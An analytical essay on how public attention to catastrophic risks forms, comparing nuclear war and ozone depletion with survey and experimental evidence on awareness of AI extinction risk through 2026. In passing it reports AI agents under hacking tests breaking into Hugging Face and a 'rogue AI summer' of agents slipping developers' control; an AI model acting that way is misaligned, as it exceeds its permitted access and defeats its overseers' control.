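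Hiroshima surely made the danger of nuclear war believable. Nobody had to be persuaded that a nuclear bomb could flatten a city. But Hiroshima can't by itself explain why the movement against nuclear weapons came and went. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer, describes cycles of activism and apparent passivity, with public involvement lapsing from 1963 until the late 1970s. The bombing was more recent in 1975, during that lapse, than in 1982, after activism had revived, and it was equally far in the past for people who marched and people who stayed at home.

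By 1982 the news had changed. Reagan was building up the armed forces, the United States was preparing to station new missiles in West Germany, and a Defense Department official said that Americans could survive a nuclear war in covered ditches "if there are enough shovels to go around". None of these events was a disaster, but they gave people reason to think one had become more likely.

Pictures of the real event did not affect viewers much more than fiction did. A 1970 study of the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, which Fiske reviews, found that it made viewers more anxious and more aware of nuclear war without changing their views on policy, much as *The Day After* did thirteen years later. Hiroshima may have been necessary for the attention nuclear war received in the 1980s, but it was not enough. Ozone loss is a cleaner test of whether public attention requires a past disaster,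 because no comparable disaster preceded it.

### Spray cans

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they would drift up to the stratosphere over many years, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine (Cl). The chlorine would then destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

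Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

At that point no one had measured any loss of ozone, and manufacturers objected that the whole case rested on theory. American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its products, and in 1978 the federal government banned CFCs from most spray cans.

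The public response to ozone depletion is surprising if people respond only to harm they can feel, because the danger was invisible, decades away and hypothetical. But the source was a spray can in the bathroom, and people could replace it with a roll-on or a pump spray, which cost no more. It is hard to say how much of the response came from fear and how much from the ease of switching.

Interest then faded, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict once people believed the government had dealt with the problem. Manufacturers still used CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, and world production of CFCs began to rise again in the early 1980s.

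### The hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40% since the mid-1970s. NASA soon produced false-colour satellite maps, which newspapers could print, showing a thinned region larger than the United States. The discovery is a standard example of a focusing event, although the ozone loss was over a continent with almost no inhabitants and had injured nobody.

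The word "hole" helped people understand the ozone problem. Sheldon Ungar, a sociologist, argued in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) that people grasped it more easily than climate change because it resembled something familiar, a shield with a breach that lets dangerous rays through. The image was vivid enough that people applied it to other subjects. When Ann Bostrom and colleagues interviewed people in Pittsburgh about global warming for *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994), many confused it with the ozone hole.

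Yet few Americans seem to have regarded ozone loss as one of the country's main problems. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics gives no figure for the environment in April 1987, five months before the treaty, or in September 1988, a year after it. The category first appears in May 1989, at 4%, shortly after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. The table leaves out some rare answers, so the earlier figures may not have been zero, but they must have been small. Ozone loss got attention, in that people had heard of it and talked about it, but it never had much salience.

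The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed on September 16, 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Public alarm about the hole only partly explains the agreement. Countries had agreed on a framework for cooperation, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before Farman and his colleagues reported the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole was not a basis for the negotiations, because scientists had not yet established its cause. In September 1987, NASA aircraft were still flying from Chile to collect the measurements that tied the hole to chlorine.

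The negotiators relied instead on an international scientific assessment that gave all sides the same estimates of future losses. They also relied on Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, who pressed reluctant governments to compromise. A treaty also made economic sense, at least for the United States. Sunstein cites an Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion.

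Support from American industry also helped the treaty. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and the American industry's lobbying group came out in favour of international limits. American firms had been under the spray-can ban since 1978 while their European competitors still sold CFC aerosols, so a treaty that bound everyone looked better to them than further American laws. Through that ban, the consumers of the 1970s may have contributed more to the treaty than the newspaper readers of 1987 did.

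### What took the place of a nearby disaster

Both dangers had a memorable image and a mechanism that scientists could explain in a minute or two. Judging by *The Day After*, an image alone seems to produce a few weeks of attention. The mechanism mattered especially for ozone, because it gave people a reason to act eleven years before anyone saw the hole. Nobody disputed the mechanism for nuclear weapons, and people argued instead about whether anyone would use them.

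The two threats differed more in what people could do about them. Fiske found that antinuclear activists did not hold dramatically different opinions from other Americans, but they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, pictured it in more detail, and believed that citizens acting together could prevent it. These are correlations, and activism may well have strengthened the belief rather than resulted from it. But they fit the finding that *The Day After* left people thinking more about nuclear war and feeling less able to stop it. That October, the astronomer Carl Sagan described "nuclear winter", the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause, in Parade magazine. The article advised readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, whereas shoppers worried about ozone could choose not to buy aerosol cans.

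The freeze also depended on a mass movement, unlike the ozone treaty. Its organisers had churches, local chapters and a simple demand, and they kept the subject in the news while most Americans were naming unemployment as the country's main problem. Environmental groups campaigned and sued over CFCs, but they held no rally like the one that filled Central Park for the freeze. The ozone campaign got its treaty within thirteen years of the first warning, when substitutes for CFCs were being developed and the largest producer was willing to sell them. The freeze required the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building weapons that both considered essential, and they never adopted it.

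## Surveys and experiments on awareness of extinction risk from AI

People may leave AI out of their answers to Gallup because they have never thought of it as a danger to human survival, or because they have but consider inflation a bigger problem today. An open question about extinction can help distinguish these explanations. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, has asked Americans five times since December 2022 to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable.

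Anyone whose list includes AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" on its own doesn't count. The order of the answers doesn't affect the headline figure, so a person who lists AI third counts the same as someone who lists it first.

This is unprompted awareness, because the question never mentions AI, but respondents get much more help than they do with Gallup's question. They are told to think about extinction, can consider a whole century and are asked for three answers. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity could list it, even if they would never call it the country's main problem.

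### From 7% to 34%

The Observatory gives its sample size as 300, and the table uses that figure throughout. The April 2023 survey had 350 participants, but using 300 instead hardly changes the results.

| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 2.8 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | 2.7 |

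With a sample this small, each figure has a wide margin of error. For a share *p* of *n* people, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) = 0.054

The 34% could therefore be anything from about 29% to 39%, even if the sample were a perfectly random one. The *z* in the last column compares each change with the change that chance alone would typically produce. With *p* as the average of the two shares, the latest step works out as:

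*z* = (0.34 − 0.24) ÷ √(2 × 0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 300) = 0.10 ÷ 0.037 = 2.7

If awareness had not changed, a difference this large between two surveys would occur less than 1% of the time. But a gap as large as the one between 12% and 15% would occur by chance more than 25% of the time, so there is no good evidence that awareness rose between April 2023 and April 2024.

Awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction doesn't seem to have fallen since May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a widely reported statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making extinction risk from AI a global priority. Public attention to COVID-19 and to the war in Ukraine, by contrast, dropped within months of a peak in coverage. Awareness of the AI risk has perhaps lasted because it is more like a fact people have learned than something they are currently thinking about.

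The Observatory suspects that awareness has risen faster in 2026 than in the two years before, perhaps as fast as after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The measured pace rose from about 0.45 percentage points a month to 1.25. But both rates depend on the December 2025 survey, and if its result was low by chance, the earlier rate is understated and the later one overstated. Allowing for this, the *z* for the change of pace is only about 1.4, so the acceleration is not established, although the rise from 7% to 34% is far beyond sampling error.

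The Observatory says the likely causes are faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, when the press widely covered AI agents that had slipped their developers' control. If the second explanation is right, events have started to raise awareness of the risk from AI, as they did for other dangers, even though few people felt any harm. But eight months passed between the two surveys, so most of the rise could have come before the summer.

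### Who answers and who asks

The way participants were recruited is probably a bigger problem with these figures than sampling error. The Observatory finds them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A reader of the group's first report warned that Prolific's users are liberal and well educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and advised against drawing conclusions without reweighting the sample.

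Concern about AI ending humanity now varies with political leaning. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A panel with too many liberals would therefore exaggerate the growth of concern. But such a panel could understate concern if the question limited people to three answers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. More than half of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

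The Observatory acknowledges that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other, and it says the 34% is not very meaningful "by itself". Participants who type arbitrary answers probably seldom type "AI", so they would lower every figure without affecting the trend much. Participants who paste the question into a chatbot are a bigger concern, because a chatbot may well list AI. Hardly anyone would have used a chatbot to answer in December 2022, so this could make the figures rise even if awareness had not.

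The group also has a stake in the result, since it wants awareness to grow. Its wording and coding rule are simple and leave little room for judgement, and it offers its data to anyone who asks. But it chooses when to run its surveys, and one held at the end of a summer of alarming stories about AI may have measured a temporary peak in awareness.

### The same question in Britain, and with a list

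Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked British adults a very similar open question in the summer of 2024. It also used Prolific, but it removed poor-quality responses and weighted the remaining 1,452 by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote. A language model categorised the answers, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They estimate that 9% of Britons would name AI, compared with the 15% of Americans the Observatory recorded a few months earlier.

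YouGov instead shows people a list of possible causes and lets them choose up to three. The table's British list figures come from YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

| Cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities: Britain, no list (2024) | YouGov: Britain, list (2023) | YouGov: United States, list (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42% | 55% | 55% |
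| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroid | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The categories don't match exactly. Rethink Priorities grouped other weapons of mass destruction with nuclear war, and solar flares and similar events with asteroids. But the same four dangers rank highest each time, and AI ranks below all of them.

The share of Britons choosing AI rose from 5% in 2016, when YouGov first asked, to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. In YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most*, from 2016, 27% chose a pandemic, so COVID-19 seems to have added about two points. People who have lived through a pandemic may think of it as terrible but survivable. AI gained ten points in 15 months without a disaster, while ChatGPT and warnings from scientists were in the news.

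The effect of the list is easier to see after allowing for how many answers people gave. Nearly everyone gave Rethink Priorities three answers, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. As a share of all the answers:

| | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58 ÷ 300 = 19% | 38 ÷ 200 = 19% |
| AI | 9 ÷ 300 = 3% | 17 ÷ 200 = 8.5% |

Climate change takes the same share whether or not respondents see a list, so people evidently don't need reminding of it. AI's share almost triples with the list. Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons. AI may not occur to people until they see it on the list, at which point they find it plausible. Or they may have already thought of it but feared sounding silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list reassures them. Both obstacles should shrink as more politicians and scientists discuss the danger in public, so we can't tell from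 the Observatory's rising figures which one matters more.

Direct questions produce much higher figures still. In April 2023, when 12% of the Observatory's participants listed AI, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. AI ranked fifth among the nine causes YouGov named. In the same poll, 25% of people were concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes.

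Before naming any cause, YouGov had asked the same people about human extinction in general, and 43% said they were concerned. Later in the survey, 66% said they were concerned about extinction caused by nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity also fears that humanity will end. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general category that contains it. For some people, then, naming a cause seems to create part of the concern that the survey measures.

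In August 2025, 16% of YouGov's American sample chose AI from a list, while in December 24% of the Observatory's American participants named it without help. A list would be expected to raise the share, and the gap is larger than sampling error would explain. Some of it may come from wording, since the Observatory asks what "could potentially" cause extinction and YouGov asks what is most likely to. The rest probably comes from the Observatory's panel, so its figures are better evidence of a trend than of how many Americans are aware of the danger.

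Naming a cause also doesn't show how seriously people take it. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. AI also doesn't usually bring extinction to mind. Only 17% of Britons told YouGov in 2023 that their first thoughts about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential, while 52% said they thought first of everyday matters such as its effects on jobs and society.

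Using AI does not seem to have calmed these fears. In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain much of this difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65 and are presumably more likely to use the tools.

### What one article or video can do

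The Observatory first used its surveys to test how media affected people's answers. It asked people its usual question, had them read an article or watch a video about extinction risk from AI, and asked again. The first round consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. The material included a CNN interview about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a Vox article and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

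Across the surveys, the share of participants who moved AI up their list or added it ranged from 26% to 64%, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked somewhat better than articles, and women changed their estimates more than men.

The 40% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Under the Observatory's rule, someone who added AI counted as a success, while someone who dropped it counted as no change. If the material had no effect, but 10% of people added AI the second time and 10% dropped it, the rule would still show a 10% rise in awareness. The change in the average estimate doesn't have this flaw, because decreases offset increases.

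A more serious problem with both measures is that people who have just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity can easily guess what the researchers hope to read when asked to list ways humanity might end. Without a control group that watched something else, the tests can't show whether the video persuaded participants, or whether they were being polite or repeating what they had just seen.

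A second round in April 2023 tested seven more items on 50 Americans each. An Economist video scored highest on the awareness measure, at 52%, followed by items from CNN, CNBC and Time at 48% and two from Fox News at around 30%. The Observatory links the gap to trust, since about 58% of participants trusted Fox, while more than 80% had some trust in the other four outlets. But the margin of error on each survey is about 14 points, so the order of the top items is not meaningful. The items also differed in content. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while one of the Time articles was a call to shut down AI development. On the other main measure, the estimated chance of extinction, the Fox video did about as well as the Economist video.

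The Observatory did not survey participants again weeks later in either round. Its first report cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but that research concerned other messages. *The Day After* made people think more often about nuclear war for several weeks but did not change their views on policy, which is a reason for caution about the effects of a ten-minute clip.

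### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. This argument applies the finite pool of worry to two worries about the same technology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

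Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, with one group reading about AI's existential risks, another about its present risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

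The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose in the same groups, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although they should have fallen if people had a finite amount of worry. The 0.12-point rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four of them would look significant by chance.

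In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). This one result points towards distraction, but the drop did not reappear when the larger third experiment repeated the measure. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than extinction.

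This is much better evidence than the Observatory's tests, because random assignment and a control group rule out most other explanations. But the ratings were collected right after participants read a few headlines, and participants could rate every harm highly without having to choose between them. People can also stay worried about a problem while paying it less attention, as happened with climate change during the pandemic. Distraction may also occur where surveys of the public can't detect it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' time.

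### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience thought before and after hearing the argument about extinction risk from AI at length rather than in headlines. At the event, held at Harvard University on March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

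Of about 180 people who came, 89 filled in both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded was 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards. The median rose by 20 points because people answered by choosing a range, such as 40–60%, and it moved to the next range up. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

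Among the 35 who did, 29 went up and six went down. Kestin and Soares express the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the result. One is that people who moved were equally likely to go either way, and the other is that they went up with the probability actually observed, 29/35 or 0.83:

(0.83²⁹ × 0.17⁶) ÷ 0.5³⁵ ≈ 3,700

The ratio slightly overstates the support for the second hypothesis, because that hypothesis's probability was chosen to fit the data. It still makes chance a very poor explanation for the upward shift, but it doesn't show what caused the shift.

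How much people changed their estimates depended on what they already knew. Of the 15 who had heard or read only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it, though these numbers are too small to mean much. Like the Observatory's results, this suggests that the argument changes people's estimates most when it is new to them. If so, repeating it should have less and less effect.

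Before the talk, 93% of the audience members surveyed already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are presumably open to its argument, and those who disliked the talk may have left without answering the second survey. Some may have felt pressure to give the answer wanted by the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Without a control group or a later survey, the results show that a sympathetic audience was more worried right after the talk, but not whether the worry lasted.

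### The case for talking about jobs and children

Messages about extinction may raise people's estimates of the risk within minutes, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that spreading them more widely won't produce a public movement. They give three psychological reasons. People avoid or reject reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so don't grasp how fast AI could improve, and they engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. A parent, for example, can imagine losing a child far more easily than a takeover by machines.

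Their search data seem to support them. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but stayed very low compared with searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025. That month, the press reported on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had taken his own life after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The comparison is suggestive, but people searching for "AI suicide" were probably looking up a particular news story, and there has been no similar story about extinction.

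They also tested messages directly. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which in each set would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times. In its simplest form, the method scores a message like this:

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) ÷ times shown

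A message that appeared 1,000 times and was chosen as the most compelling by 350 people and the least compelling by 150 would score 0.20. There were three messages on each of six themes. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and extinction scored lowest overall. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive to extinction, ranking it fourth of the six themes.

The scores are relative, so a low one doesn't mean that a message has no effect. Even if all 18 messages had made people want to act, some would still have scored below zero. The test also measured what people said would move them, not what they did. The focus groups give a reason to doubt that the two match, at least for the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

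Other evidence fits the theory only in part. Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. But if reminders of death made people reject the message, reading or hearing about extinction should have left their estimates of the danger unchanged or lower. Their estimates rose in the Observatory's tests, at Harvard and in the first and third of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A defender of the theory could fairly answer that paid participants have to read what researchers give them, whereas in daily life people can scroll past. None of the experiments gave people that choice.

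The survey results fit the explanation from personal experience less well. No living person has seen an asteroid cause an extinction, yet more Britons named asteroids and other cosmic events as a likely cause of human extinction than named AI. COVID-19 gave nearly everyone personal experience of a pandemic, but the share of Britons who regard one as a likely cause of extinction hardly changed. Experience may determine what people campaign about but not what they believe could kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations, including the one about exponential growth, apply to AI.

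Part of the argument is also out of date. In November 2025, three years after the launch of ChatGPT, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence of growing public concern about catastrophic risks. The Observatory's figure has since risen from 24% to 34%, and liberals in particular are more worried than they were in 2023. But in a poll of voters from early summer 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), 27% considered extinction from AI likely, while only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Awareness has grown without leading to mobilisation, so Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right on that narrower claim.

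Their alternative depends on an untested hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They acknowledge that the anger could equally lead only to age limits for chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners may not have to choose between the two subjects, since reading about extinction did not consistently make people care less about AI's immediate harms.

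## AI in 2026: high concern and low priority

Between July and September 2026, millions of people came across the argument about extinction risk from AI without a researcher presenting it to them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

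On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month, and leaders of rival companies supported him.

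### How far attention rose and whether it lasted

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post therefore got at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, with much the same message.

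View counts exaggerate how many people read a warning. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, anywhere in the world, so one person can account for several views without reading the post. An earlier essay on X about AI progress, "Something Big Is Happening" (February 2026), also got well over 100 million views, as Stewartson notes in *AI could kill all humans!* (2026). In the months after that essay, the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem stayed at or below 1%.

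Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones partly because Hubinger, a senior researcher still at the company, had confirmed it. That made it "vastly more explosive", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Lichtenberg adds that many Americans had already turned against AI over data centres. He also suggests an availability cascade, a process described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which people find a claim more believable the more often they hear it, and make it more believable to others by repeating it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

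An earlier wave of alarm, in 2023, did not last. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) described people moving on as they began using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties. The 2026 wave lasted at least some weeks. On September 12, *America's great AI freakout has begun* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described worries boiling over in offices and at dinner tables. More than two weeks later, *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) told the story of Molly Kinder, a mother who stopped dead in the street when she read the warnings after dropping her children at school. These stories show that some people were still preoccupied with the danger, but not how many.

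Search data offer less evidence that the attention would last. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by mid-October, American searches for "AI" were falling while searches for "super intelligence" had tripled. Neither trend measures interest in the danger of AI. President Donald Trump had just adopted "super intelligence" as his name for AI, so many people may have been looking up his new phrase, and most people who search for "AI" probably want a product.

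Google's list of the year's top trending searches doesn't settle the matter either. Steele's *Google’s Year in Search 2026 highlights World Cup fever, GTA VI* (2026) reports that the football World Cup came first. Google ranks searches by how much they rose from the previous year, according to ケータイ Watch's report on the Japanese list, *グーグル、2026年の急上昇検索ランキングを発表* (2026). A subject that people searched for heavily in both years therefore can't come first.

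### What Americans say when pollsters ask about AI

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Only 25% were not concerned.

"Could potentially" is easy to agree with, and the 73% didn't all fear the same thing. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many respondents may have been thinking of terrorists with AI-designed weapons rather than machines that nobody can switch off. Coxon and Hubinger were warning mainly about such machines.

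Most Americans also want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, just over two weeks after Coxon's post. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

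Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are. In Labow's figures, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. The gap is wider for strong worry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in mid-September 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A Republican president who opposed slowing AI down may have widened the split.

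The public seems to have been uneasy about AI before Coxon's post, so it is hard to say how much of this concern the events of the summer created. In late June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

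More recent results suggest that unease about AI has kept growing, but not only about survival. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults, conducted in mid-October and published in December. More people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Negative expectations also rose sharply for AI's effects on the environment and on schools, and young adults drove those increases. Someone who hears that Americans have turned against AI could therefore easily overestimate how many are thinking about extinction.

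### Where AI ranks among other problems

Gallup's October poll was the first conducted entirely after Coxon's post, because the September interviews had begun a week before it. By October, Americans had spent weeks hearing that AI might kill everyone, but no more than 1% of respondents named computers or technology as the country's main problem, as in every month since April.

According to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), the AI scientists and company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Hardly anyone names AI or pandemics in response to Gallup's open question, so the public already ranks the two about equally low.

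Election polls also showed that AI was a low priority for voters. In late October and early November, voters cared far more about the economy and the cost of living than about AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Polling after the election put AI last among the issues, at 1%. Senior congressional staff had expected this. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them in April which three issues would matter most to voters, 6% included AI or data centres, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

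Voters who worry about AI also have little reason to choose a candidate because of it. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. If the parties seemed more different on AI, more people might base their vote on it, even if they were no more afraid of it than before.

The Argument, a magazine, conducted one of the most useful polls on this question, because it asked the same 3,008 registered voters about both belief and priority. As Jain's report on that poll showed, 27% thought extinction because of AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain also gives the overlap between the groups, with 25% of voters considering extinction likely but leaving AI out of their top two. The other cells follow by subtraction:

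| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% (2 ÷ 27) of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two political issues, compared with about 5% (4 ÷ 73) of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, which alone could account for a difference this small. People who believed AI would probably wipe out humanity were therefore hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top political issue.

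This is bad news for a campaign that hopes to make AI a voting issue simply by persuading more people that extinction is likely. Most of the voters who gave AI priority apparently did so for other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills. But the poll predates Coxon's resignation, and the 2% represents only about 60 people. The magazine's headline also goes too far in claiming that these voters "don't care", because people can care about many more issues than the two they name.

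Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that voters who are concerned about AI still rank it below the price of groceries because the danger stays theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries, likewise concludes that daily experience shapes what people name as their country's main problem more than outside indicators do.

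Some respondents may not have meant their first answer very seriously, since people can say in a survey that extinction is likely without having to act on it.

### How much the form of the question explains

The figures fall steadily as questions demand more of the respondent:

| Americans' answers in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (September) | 73% |
| Very concerned about this (September) | 38% |
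| Think extinction because of AI is likely (voters, May–June) | 27% |
| Put AI among their top two issues (voters, May–June) | 6% |
| Named computers or technology as the country's main problem (October) | 1% |

Different pollsters asked these questions in different months, so the steps are approximate. But the fall from 27% to 6% happened within a single poll, so different samples can't explain it. Having to choose between issues seems to matter more than having to think of AI unaided.

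Small changes in wording matter too. In October 2025, 53% of adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That is about twice the 27% in The Argument's poll eight months later. Fear probably didn't halve in that time, since other polls show concern rising. A respondent might think AI could "destroy humanity" by ruining what makes life worthwhile, without killing everyone.

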